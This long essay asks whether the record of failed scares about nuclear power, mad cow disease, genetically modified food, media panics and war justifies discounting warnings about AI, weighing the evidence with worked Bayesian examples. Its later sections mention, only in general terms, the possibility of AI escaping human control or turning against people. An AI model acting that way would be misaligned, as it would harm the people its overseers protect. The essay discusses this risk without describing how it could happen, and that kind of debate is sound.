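The decline of American nuclear power began before the Three Mile Island accident. For *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, the energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman examined the history of every American reactor. The last order came in 1978, the year before the accident, and by then utilities were ordering very few reactors. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. In a later article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculated that 40% of cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

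Koomey and Hultman blame economics for most of this. American demand for electricity had grown by about 7% a year in the 1960s, and utilities planned their reactors expecting that to continue. Growth fell to around 3% after the 1973 oil shock. Utilities normally keep 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at the busiest hour, but by 1975 the national margin was 35%. Interest rates then climbed to about 20%, which made it ruinous to borrow for a plant that would earn nothing for years. Builders had also started many reactors with as little as a tenth of the design finished. France, Germany and Britain also had delays and rising costs, without an accident like Three Mile Island.

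The other 60% of the cancellations came after the accident, but the date of a cancellation doesn't show its cause. A utility with too much capacity might have held on to a half-built reactor for years, hoping demand would recover, and given up only when the new rules made it more expensive. Koomey and Hultman accept that the rules raised costs and delayed plants already under construction. Reactors begun in 1973 and 1974 took much longer to build than earlier ones, perhaps because they were just far enough along in 1979 to need expensive changes. But Koomey and Hultman doubt that utilities would have ordered new reactors in the 1980s even if the accident had never happened. That seems right, at least for the early 1980s, when utilities had more plants than they needed. It is harder to say what utilities would have done once demand caught up.

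Estimates of how many people died because America built fewer reactors depend almost entirely on how many it would otherwise have built. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (2024), a draft by Poberejsky and Gex, argues that the 1979 Three Mile Island accident halted the growth of the American fleet, and that nuclear power could have prevented some 2.3 million premature deaths by replacing fossil fuels. Their account begins with an old goal of 1,000 American nuclear plants by 2000. Utilities had been backing away from expansion on that scale since 1974, so the accident can explain only part of the shortfall.

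In another draft from the same year, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) found that growth in the number of nuclear plants fell sharply and permanently after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, mostly in democracies. They estimate that the slowdown led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution, but warn readers not to take the number literally. Most plants that opened in the early 1980s had been ordered a decade earlier, so some of the slowdown after Chernobyl may reflect decisions utilities made in the 1970s.

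They also found evidence on who profited from the alarm. After Chernobyl, American fossil fuel companies gave more money to congressional candidates, and members of Congress who received it became more likely to vote against nuclear power, a link that did not exist before the accident. Newspapers that carried more fossil fuel advertising began to publish more anti-nuclear articles than their rivals. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by the miners' unions made more speeches against nuclear power, but not about other questions of public safety. This suggests that a scare can have effects long after the public would have moved on if an organised group has a reason to keep using it, though it doesn't show that anyone manufactured the public's fear.

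### What the stricter rules bought

People who call the response to Three Mile Island an overreaction also overlook the safety reforms it produced. The accident exposed real faults, including misleading instruments and inadequate operator training. The NRC then required better equipment and training, regular emergency drills, and at least two resident inspectors for every plant, and the industry set up its own body to police safety. One expected death was a poor measure of how dangerous the plants had been, because the same confusion in another control room could have led to a much worse accident.

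*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents and incidents, offers some evidence that the reforms worked. The pattern of damage changed abruptly soon after Three Mile Island, and moderately severe accidents became less common. After Chernobyl, accidents of all kinds became less frequent. But neither set of reforms did much about the rare, enormous losses that account for most of the total, such as Fukushima, which came 32 years after Three Mile Island and 25 after Chernobyl. The timing of these improvements fits the view that stricter rules prevented accidents, though engineers were also gaining experience and might have made some of the improvements anyway.

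Alarm can even make people less safe. Makarin and colleagues found that democracies, with few new reactors to replace old ones, kept the old ones running past their planned retirement dates, and that such plants have more accidents. Public fear of reactors therefore left people living near older, more dangerous ones. The same fear led to both better rules for existing plants and a halt to new ones, but only the rules made much sense as a safety measure.

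### The price of closing reactors after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan then stopped all its reactors and burned imported fossil fuels instead, which made electricity more expensive. Prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) compared deaths in 21 cities and found that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather.

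They estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in the 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. By then, radiation from the accident had caused no confirmed deaths, though one model projected about 130 in the long run, and the evacuation had led to 1,232 deaths. The cities hold only 28% of Japan's population, so the national toll from higher prices was probably larger than the toll of the accident, as the paper concluded. But the comparison depends on which deaths are counted. The official count of disaster-related deaths in Fukushima prefecture has since passed 2,300, and the evacuation caused many of them. The evacuation was also a precaution, and some researchers think it went too far.

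Comparing the two tolls has a more basic problem, which is that closing reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. The deaths from cold should be compared with the deaths that the closures could be expected to prevent, which depend on the chance of another accident at a Japanese plant. Japan is prone to earthquakes and had just discovered that its sea walls were too low, so it had good reason to shut its reactors for inspection, but less reason to keep all of them shut for years.

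Germany's case is easier to judge because it has almost no tsunamis and its reactors had not failed. The government closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and the last three in 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of German power plants to predict how much each plant would produce given demand, fuel prices, renewable output and grid limits. They then simulated a Germany that had kept its reactors and compared it with the Germany that closed them. Coal plants and imports made up for most of the lost electricity. They estimated that the closures cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly because people died from breathing the extra pollution. Even the lowest figure is large, but the total depends a good deal on the method, since an earlier version of the paper put it at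 about $12 billion.

The cost-loss rule gives a rough idea of how dangerous the reactors would have to be to justify it. Take a cost of €3 billion a year, and suppose that an accident would do €200 billion of damage, a little more than the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima. Closing the reactors is worthwhile if the yearly chance of an accident is greater than:

3 / 200 = 1.5%

That is one accident every 67 years among eight reactors. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a combined 15,000 years or so, with two such disasters, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, eight reactors would have one about every 940 years, so the danger would have to be about 14 times greater than the record suggests for the closures to be worthwhile. Jarvis and colleagues likewise conclude that policymakers would have had to overestimate the risk or cost of an accident significantly to think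 they were.

The calculation could be wrong in several ways. An accident near a large German city might cost far more than €200 billion, and two disasters are too few for a reliable estimate. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* estimates the expected yearly loss from nuclear accidents at $1.5 billion, but only by assuming that none can be worse than Fukushima. The closures also reduced nuclear waste, a benefit that is hard to value. Germany had already decided to give up nuclear power about a decade before Fukushima. A later government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision after the accident, so part of what looks like panic was a return to an older policy that many Germans had wanted since the 1970s.

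WePlanet (2026), an environmental group that campaigns for nuclear power, gives a higher estimate of about 24,000 premature deaths between 2011 and March 2026. It assumes that fossil fuels, nearly all of them coal, replaced almost all of the lost electricity, whereas Jarvis and colleagues found that imports replaced a substantial part. Both agree that the closures killed people, and many more than radiation from Fukushima is likely to kill.

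Yet 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey cited in *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022). Older Germans remember keeping their children indoors after Chernobyl. They have no similar memories of deaths from coal, because doctors cannot trace a particular heart attack to a particular plant. In this case, public alarm shifted the danger from a hazard Germans dreaded to one they hardly noticed, without reducing the total.

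### British beef and the policy of reassurance

Germans had good information about reactors and feared them anyway. The British public had been given poor information about beef, and believed it.

In 1986 British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which destroys the brains of cattle and spread through feed made from the remains of other cattle. The government banned such feed in 1988 and, the next year, banned the riskiest parts of the animal, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food. A scientific working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood judged in 1989 that the disease was most unlikely to affect people, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers and officials repeated the reassurance much more often than the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old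 daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, and that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE. The European Union banned exports of British beef within days. Farmers eventually had to destroy more than four million cattle.

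A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips reported in October 2000 that the government had not lied about BSE. Ministers and officials had sincerely believed that the risk to people was remote, but they were so anxious to prevent an irrational scare that they gave the public more certainty than the science supported. The inquiry concluded that the campaign of reassurance "was a mistake" and that people felt betrayed when the truth came out. It also found that reassurance had weakened the precautions. Many of those responsible for keeping risky offal out of food did not believe that BSE threatened human life, and some enforced the rules slackly.

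A small chance of an enormous loss can justify large precautions, and the government deserves credit for taking several. It could have explained this reasoning to the public, but it treated "unlikely" as though it meant "safe", perhaps because officials feared that people would stop eating beef if they heard about the uncertainty.

In 2000, Azra Ghani and colleagues calculated in Nature that the deaths so far from variant CJD, the human disease linked to eating beef infected with BSE, were consistent with an eventual total between 63 and 136,000. The actual number in Britain has been 178. Someone who stopped eating beef in 1996 was avoiding what turned out to be a very small risk, but calling this an overreaction would be outcome bias, because nobody could rule out a catastrophe at the time.

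### Did BSE turn Europe against modified food?

Genetically modified crops reached European shops in the same year as the BSE announcement. Scientists had altered the plants' genes, for example to make soya survive a weedkiller. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed twenty years of evidence and found no sign that the modified foods on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. But Europeans had strongly resisted them. From October 1998 to May 2004 the European Union approved no new modified crops, an unofficial moratorium that a World Trade Organization panel later found had caused unjustified delays.

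A popular explanation for European alarm about genetically modified food is that BSE had destroyed trust in official assurances about food. The best direct evidence comes from 55 discussion groups that Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues ran in five countries for *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2001). Participants often brought up BSE without prompting. They treated it as a typical example of how governments and companies behave when a product might be dangerous, and expected the same behaviour again, though few confused the two risks.

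Frewer, Miles and Marsh (2002), in *The Media and Genetically Modified Foods*, tracked British attitudes through a food scare, including a rare measurement from before it began. In spring 1999 newspapers were full of "Frankenstein food", partly because of a dispute over an experiment in which the biochemist Árpád Pusztai had fed modified potatoes to rats. People saw more risk in modified food while the coverage was at its height, and less once it died down. They also saw fewer benefits, and this change was still there a year later. The lasting change matters because the first modified crops mostly helped farmers, so European shoppers already had almost nothing to lose by refusing them.

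The study supports the idea that media coverage can amplify perceived risk, but we can learn little about BSE from it. People's fear subsided quickly when newspapers reduced their coverage, which suggests that lost trust was not its main cause. There was also no comparison group of Britons who had missed the beef crisis.

Other facts fit the popular explanation badly. In February 1996, weeks before Dorrell's announcement, two British supermarket chains began selling a purée made from genetically modified tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and it sold well for more than two years after the announcement. In Austria, which had had no cases of BSE, more than a fifth of the electorate signed a petition against genetic engineering in April 1997. Britain, which had by far the most BSE, was not among the five governments that announced in June 1999 that they would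 block new approvals.

BSE was probably one cause among several. It gave people an example of a broken promise about food, which they were likely to remember when a new dispute started. American exporters may have started that dispute in late 1996, when they shipped modified soya to Europe mixed with the ordinary kind. Shoppers had been able to choose whether to buy the tomato purée, but they had no such choice with the soya because they could not tell which kind they were eating.

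The harm from resistance to genetically modified crops is harder to estimate than the harm from closing nuclear reactors, because it comes largely from the absence of crops that nobody developed. Europeans could do without such crops, but poorer countries sometimes needed them. In 2002, during a severe food shortage, Zambia's government refused American food aid that contained genetically modified maize. It cited health fears and also worried about losing exports to Europe.

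### When distrust is reasonable

False alarms can make people respond too weakly to the next warning. When an assurance of safety proves false, people can also respond too strongly to the next product that officials call safe. Koomey and Hultman think Three Mile Island damaged the nuclear industry's credibility largely because the industry had told Americans that such an accident could not happen in the United States.

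Some loss of trust is simply good reasoning. Imagine a shopper who thinks there is an 80% chance that food officials are careful, and a 20% chance that they call everything safe. Careful officials wrongly approve a dangerous food 5% of the time. Then a food they had approved turns out to be dangerous. The chance that they are careful falls to:

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 17%

A new food then appears, which the shopper would consider 10% likely to be dangerous if officials said nothing. Officials call it safe. Before the scandal, their assurance would have lowered her estimate to 2.6%, but now she lowers it only to 8.6%. Without making any mistake, she is more than three times as worried about the new food as she would have been before the scandal, although nobody has learned anything about the food itself.

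Her estimate still should not rise above 10%, because reassurances from officials who call everything safe give her no information either way. A higher estimate would be fair if the scandal also shows that officials inspect food badly, since new products may then really be more dangerous. Distrust becomes a bias when people treat a reassurance as a sign of danger, or when they go on ignoring evidence from researchers who had nothing to do with the broken promise. Many opponents of modified food went further than this reasoning justifies, but the people in the discussion groups were sensible to ask who would be watching and whether they would admit a mistake.

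More facts about genes would not have answered those questions. In 2000 Britain gave responsibility for food safety to a new Food Standards Agency, because the ministry that had handled BSE was also supposed to promote farming. The agency promised to publish its advice and to be open about uncertainty. An AI company that assures the public its models are safe has the same conflict of interest as the old ministry, so people would have reason to doubt its assurances even before it had broken any promises.

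## Is the record of failed scares a reason to discount warnings about AI?

People who doubt warnings about AI often point out that earlier generations also expected disasters that did not come. If most predictions of disaster fail, it may be sensible to expect the next one to fail before looking at its details. An insurer reasons similarly when it charges young drivers more without knowing how each of them drives, because young drivers as a group have more accidents. Whether this reasoning is sound depends on how often predictions of disaster have been wrong and on whether warnings about AI belong in the same group.

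### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The most systematic count of false alarms comes from health and the environment. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a collection of cases in which governments had ignored warnings. Its editors had also invited industry to submit cases in which governments had acted on false alarms, but received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the agency's 2013 sequel, and compiled 88 cases that someone had described as needless regulation.

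They upheld the complaint only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. Just four cases passed:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
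| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four were the swine flu vaccinations of 1976, a cancer warning on saccharin, American reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a decision in 1971 to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. The United States required the saccharin warning in 1977 because the sweetener gave rats bladder cancer. Scientists later concluded that it does not affect people the same way, but regulators could not have known that then, so the label may have been a reasonable precaution.

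Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", which goes further than their evidence. They examined only cases that critics had already complained about, so four out of 88 measures how often such complaints hold up. We can't infer from it how often warnings are wrong. They also wrote that false alarms are rare compared with misses, but they did not count misses in the same way.

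The share of false alarms also depends on how one sorts the cases. Adding the 11 unregulated alarms would raise it from 5% to 17%. One of the 11 is the MMR scare, which Hansen and Tickner left out only because no government restricted the vaccine. Most people would call it a false alarm, since large studies found no link with autism and vaccination rates fell in Britain anyway. But the 11 also include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured women, so 17% would be too high. The most extreme count, which treats every case except the 28 real risks as a false alarm, would give 68%.

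In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) considered even some of the "real" risks doubtful. He was responding to the journal article behind the chapter, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). According to Cox, the researchers had labelled risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, in one case relying on an assumption about how much contaminated soil children swallow. Anyone using such generous criteria would find few false alarms even if there were many. Hansen and Tickner accept that the sorting is partly subjective, and they published the full list so that others could repeat it.

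Their chapter also appeared in a report with a clear point of view. According to PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster prevention, the report recommends wider use of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators may act before anyone has proved harm. Another chapter, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, attributes much of the opposition to vested interests. But people who allege false alarms can have interests too, and Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited scientists to cast doubt on risks. The review is a good reason to check any list of "false alarms" before relying on it, because some of the entries are likely to be real dangers.

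### Radio, comic books and television

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, argues that society has repeated much the same panic over comic books, television, video games and social media.

The cycle has four stages. People begin to worry about a rapidly spreading technology, usually about its effect on children. Politicians take up the cause, which makes them look tough on a powerful industry, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start again with the questions their predecessors asked about the previous technology. Before they can finish, a newer technology arrives and people worry about that instead. In 1954, for example,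 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. His work helped bring about legal restrictions on comics, but teenage aggression remained a problem, and people later blamed it on video games.

Orben found that evidence did not settle any of these disputes about earlier technologies and that society "simply moves on", so the record doesn't prove that the fears were groundless. People can stop asking whether television makes children violent without anyone having found out. *Too Much Too Much*, from Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that collects old worries about technology, cites Orben's cycle but wrongly describes it as one in which people eventually discover that novels, and then radio, do no harm. Orben is wary of restricting technologies as a precaution, because this could block useful ones. But she also takes seriously the philosopher David Collingridge's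 argument that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, society depends on it too much to control it easily.

Orben's cases are most relevant to worries about children and chatbots, the latest medium to enter the home, and much less relevant to the gravest warnings about AI. Preston feared for children's nerves, sleep and appetite, and a mistake about those is weak evidence about whether AI could escape human control.

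### Predictions that civilisation would end

The closest precedents for warnings on that scale are predictions about war. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) collects several from people the public had reason to take seriously. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, said the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second World War, the novelist H. G. Wells wrote that the end of all life was close, and the diplomat Joseph Grew thought war with the Soviet Union was as certain as anything could be. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent.

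Mueller suspects that people who warn about AI have learned to be more careful. He writes that if they put the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and humanity survives the decade, they can claim to have been "90 percent right".

A list of failed predictions makes people who warn of disaster look unreliable because it leaves out the warnings that proved right. It also mixes predictions that were wrong with warnings that may have helped. Mueller agrees with a New York Times editorial that societies can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to. If fear of nuclear war helped restrain governments, some of the alarm he mocks contributed to the outcome he celebrates. As with Y2K, the absence of disaster does not establish whether the danger was imaginary.

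Ben Landau-Taylor offers a stronger version of the sceptical case in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). He describes a sequence that has recurred since the First World War. Intellectuals identify something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right. Some of them then argue, on much looser assumptions, that it could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the vivid version without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument. The careful intellectuals never have to admit a mistake, because they only said that disaster was possible.

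Some of Landau-Taylor's examples are open to the same objection as Mueller's. He says that wealthy countries mostly solved the pollution problem by requiring cleaner technology in the 1970s, which suggests that people acted on the warnings. He also treats global warming as an apocalypse that failed to arrive, while Hansen and Tickner list it among the real risks that critics had wrongly called false alarms. They were judging different predictions. Some activists expected warming to make the planet uninhabitable, which has not happened, but the planet has warmed, as climate scientists said it would.

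Landau-Taylor's criticism of the step from "possible" to "soon" is harder to answer. If many people have made that step in the same way and been wrong, the next person to make it deserves less trust. He thinks experts who expect an AI disaster soon are relying on little more than a shared feeling. This is too harsh on predictions of when powerful AI will arrive, since METR has measured how quickly the length of the tasks AI can complete is growing. But nobody has a comparable measurement of how likely such a system is to turn against people, so his objection mostly holds on that question. He does not think the pattern of failed predictions settles the matter, and says each prediction needs to be judged on its technical merits.

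### Choosing what to compare AI with

A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to estimate a new risk. AI belongs to many reference classes. It is a new medium that worries parents, a technology that experts have called an existential threat, and potentially a rival more capable than humans. Someone who compares AI with radio will expect very little harm, but someone who compares it with what humans have done to less capable animals will expect a lot.

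In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) found that the starting estimate of the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which reference classes he used and how he combined them. He concluded that history offers a reason for concern that does not depend on speculation, though most of the classes did not support the view that extinction is more likely than not. The same exercise gave estimates of 5% to 60% for the share of resources now controlled by people that would pass to AI.

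Even within one class, the answer depends on what counts as a case. A simple formula called the rule of succession estimates the chance of something that has never happened in n opportunities:

chance next time = 1 / (n + 2)

If we count 98 failed predictions that civilisation would end, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 1 in 100 chance of being right. The rule favours the person giving the warning, because it assumes that we knew nothing about the odds to begin with. But many of those predictions were about the same nuclear war, and ten people who wrongly predict the same war have made one mistake between them, or at least far fewer than ten independent ones. If the 98 predictions covered only eight separate dangers, the chance rises to 1 in 10.

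### The argument from coffee

Sometimes the argument from failed scares rests on a single case. According to the essay *the doomers were right*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared fears about AI to fears about coffee. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has criticized this kind of argument. In his summary, someone once worried about coffee and nothing bad happened, so nothing bad will come of AI either. He compares this to learning that someone was wrong to deny that halibut are fish, and concluding that AI must be a fish too.

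The obvious reply is to name warnings that people should have heeded. Alexander mentions tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin, all of which hurt many people before society took the dangers seriously enough. He also disputes that coffee is an example of a failed scare. Kings and queens feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and he thinks coffee houses did help people organise revolutions in England and France.

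Alexander then looks for a better argument. Perhaps the coffee story is meant to remind listeners of many other panics that came to nothing. That would support a general rule only if panics were more common than cases of people ignoring a real danger, and he doubts that anyone could establish this. Claims that people are naturally biased towards worrying too much have the same problem, since others can claim that people are biased towards ignoring danger. Or the story might be one small piece of evidence among many. That would be reasonable if the speaker had picked a past worry at random, but a speaker who looked for a failed one was certain to find it.

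Alexander admits that people on his own side argue this way too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. Alexander once found this story a useful warning against calling superintelligent AI impossible. He now thinks it has the same flaw as the coffee argument, because experts have also been right to call many things impossible, such as perpetual motion machines.

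Alexander's criticism works against anyone who cites one or two convenient examples. It works less well against Landau-Taylor, who claims that a particular style of reasoning keeps failing and explains why. Answering him would require showing that the case for worrying about AI does not depend on that style of reasoning.

### How fast should a warner lose credibility?

Apart from what happened with other dangers, people can judge those who warn about AI by what happens after they speak. Imagine a listener who thinks two explanations of a warning are equally likely. Either the warner is sound, and there is a 10% chance of disaster in each period, as the warner says, or the warner is crying wolf and the true chance is 0.1%. A period might be a year or a decade. After one quiet period, the probability that the warner is sound falls to:

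(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 47%

A quiet period was likely either way, so it hardly changes anything. A warner who says that disaster is 95% likely takes a much greater gamble:

| Quiet periods so far | Belief in a warner who said 10% | Belief in a warner who said 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 47% | 5% |
| 2 | 45% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 26% | almost 0% |

After ten periods without a disaster, the listener should still put the chance of one in the next period at about 2.7%, mostly because the warner may yet be right. Under the cost-loss rule, a precaution that costs 1% of the loss it would prevent is still worth taking, since 1% is less than 2.7%.

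Mueller's examples fit this arithmetic well. Morgenthau was almost certain of nuclear war, so he deserved to lose credibility quickly as years passed without one. People who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% deserve to lose credibility more slowly, and Mueller is right that this makes them hard to prove wrong. In this example, it would take 29 quiet periods for belief in the warner to fall below 5%. But they have claimed much less than Morgenthau did, and a sceptic who is 90% sure that there will be no catastrophe does not really disagree with them.

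Some sceptics would object to starting at even odds. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the claim of a significant near-term existential risk from AI is implausible to begin with, and that nobody has offered enough evidence to overcome this. A listener who agrees might start with only a 1% chance that the warner is sound. Ten quiet periods would lower this to about 0.4%. A listener who started at 90% would still be at 76%. The quiet periods are equally strong evidence for both listeners, so they still disagree because of where they started.

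The record of earlier scares can properly count here. If people who make similar arguments have usually been wrong, the listener should start with lower odds that the warning is right. How much lower depends on the reference class, so the dispute over which past warnings are comparable applies here too. But the listener should not count every failed alarm, whatever its subject, against the person speaking now.

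Hendershott (2026) gives a candid example of this in *The Boy Who Cried AI*. She says many people dismiss warnings about AI because they have heard too many about the climate, the pandemic and other things. Her own example is her house, which has stood on the shore for more than a century and which she was told the sea would take. She accepts that those who warn about AI may be right. Yet most of them had no part in forecasting sea levels, and one house still standing is poor evidence about those forecasts anyway. Her flood insurance has become much more expensive, which suggests that insurers, who have money at stake, take the danger more seriously than she does.

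### When the danger is growing

The worked example assumes that the risk is the same in every period. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* deals with risks that grow. A doctor warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies.

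The doctor never made a false prediction. Nobody knew which dose would be too much, and a useful warning had to come before the fatal one. Alexander thinks critics of a California AI safety bill made the patient's mistake when they argued that, because people had worried about smaller models that turned out to be harmless, they had no grounds for worrying about larger ones.

If a risk is growing, a listener can have more reason to worry after several quiet periods than before them. Suppose the warner says that the chance of disaster is 1% in the first period and doubles each period, while the alternative is still a constant 0.1%. After three quiet periods, the listener's confidence in the warner falls slightly, from 50% to 48%. But the warner now puts the risk in the next period at 8%, so the listener's estimate of the next period's risk is about seven times what it was at the start, up from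 0.55% to 3.9%.

Alexander accepts that some repeated warnings deserve contempt. He imagines a woman called Penny Panic who says before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. The danger doesn't grow just because another election has arrived, so she should lose credibility each time she is wrong, and lose it quickly if she claimed to be nearly certain. He thinks AI is more like the drug, because AI becomes more powerful with time.

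The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a more powerful technology is not always more dangerous, whereas a drug is always poisonous at a high enough dose. Airliners have become much larger since the 1950s, yet flying has become far safer because engineers learned from accidents. If methods of controlling AI improve as fast as AI does, the risk might stay level or fall, and quiet years would then be as reassuring as they are in Penny's case.

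Warners could also excuse every failed prediction by saying that the next model is the one to fear. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known advocates of this view, of telling stories instead of providing evidence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. All three critics work at an AI company and begin by saying that people accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world, so they are hardly neutral. But listeners can't check a warning that predicts nothing before the final disaster. If the doctor had said that 500 mg would damage the patient's liver, and a blood test had shown that it did, the patient would have had a good reason to refuse 1,000 mg.

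### Nobody can look back on an extinction

Anyone who reviews past predictions of human extinction will find that they all failed, because if one had come true, nobody would be left to review them. This is a selection effect, meaning that the way we get evidence limits what it can include.

If 1,000 civilisations each face a 10% risk of extinction in every period, and another 1,000 face a 0.1% risk, about 349 of the first group and 990 of the second will survive ten periods. Historians in every surviving civilisation can truthfully report that no prediction of their own extinction has ever come true, even though nearly two thirds of the higher-risk group has died out.

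Survival is still some evidence of safety. A survivor who doesn't know which group she belongs to should put the chance that she is in the endangered one at 349 / (349 + 990), or 26%, as in the worked example. Some philosophers deny that survival is evidence at all, arguing that a survivor could never have observed anything else. Either way, a perfect record of failed extinction predictions doesn't prove that such predictions are always wrong.

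The selection effect does little to excuse the failed predictions on Mueller's list, because most were of wars that would have left plenty of survivors to confirm them. It also doesn't help people who warn of an AI disaster that would kill millions but not everyone. People have survived to record disasters on that scale, including the Black Death and the Second World War, so a fair record of such warnings could include successes.

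A good explanation for why evidence is missing does not count as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that by the time there is concrete proof of an existential risk, it may be too late to act, but they add that the same is true of an alien invasion, which governments sensibly ignore. To persuade governments to treat AI differently, people who warn about it need evidence about AI itself, such as tests of how current systems behave.

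### Does the warner gain from alarm?

People who cannot judge the evidence for a warning often judge the motives of the person giving it. Some critics think that alarm about AI is partly a way of selling it. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull The Plug, calls this criti-hype, meaning exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, notes that the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic are considering share offerings that could value them at a trillion dollars. Investors at that price want to hear that they are buying something extraordinary, and Serazio suggests that calling AI powerful enough to wipe out civilisation also implies that it can handle routine work such as email.

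Neither writer concludes that the danger is imaginary. Serazio thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, whatever the speaker intends. Jones calls the risk that AI could build biological weapons or attack vital infrastructure "very real", and complains that constant exaggeration leaves the public unable to tell a serious warning from a sales pitch.

Motive matters because a warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that the person would have been less likely to give it if there were no danger. Suppose a chief executive who profits from alarm would issue a warning with 80% probability if AI were dangerous, and with 60% probability if it were not. A listener who began with a 10% belief in the danger should raise it only to:

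(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 13%

Now suppose that someone who stands to lose by speaking out has a 20% chance of doing so if AI is dangerous and a 2% chance if it is not. That person's warning should raise the listener's belief that AI is dangerous to about 53%. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a warning deserves less weight when the speaker profits from it than when the speaker stands to lose by it. The chief executive's warning is still not a sign that AI is safe.

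It is also unclear how much alarm helps to sell AI. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs, so companies do not seem to rely on fear in their advertising to customers. Investors may respond differently, but companies that use frightening talk also risk lawsuits and regulation. Jones suspects that companies want rules that burden their rivals, but raising alarm would be a risky way to get them. Industries with dangerous products have more often played down the danger, as in the cases of manufactured doubt that Hansen and Tickner describe.

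Another complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI already does. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, cites the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe, who thinks such talk may provide a convenient smokescreen, whether or not anyone intends it to. Ball would rather hear about fraud, deepfakes and the theft of artists' work. Public attention is limited, so the worry is reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether the larger danger exists.

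The charge of criti-hype applies less well to researchers who resign. Giving up a well-paid job to criticise an employer is good evidence that they mean what they say. Ball believes that Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, was acting in good faith. Serazio still counts Coxon's warning as part of the sales pitch, because he thinks intentions do not matter. Former employees may also want something other than money, such as attention, and some may still own shares in the company they criticise.

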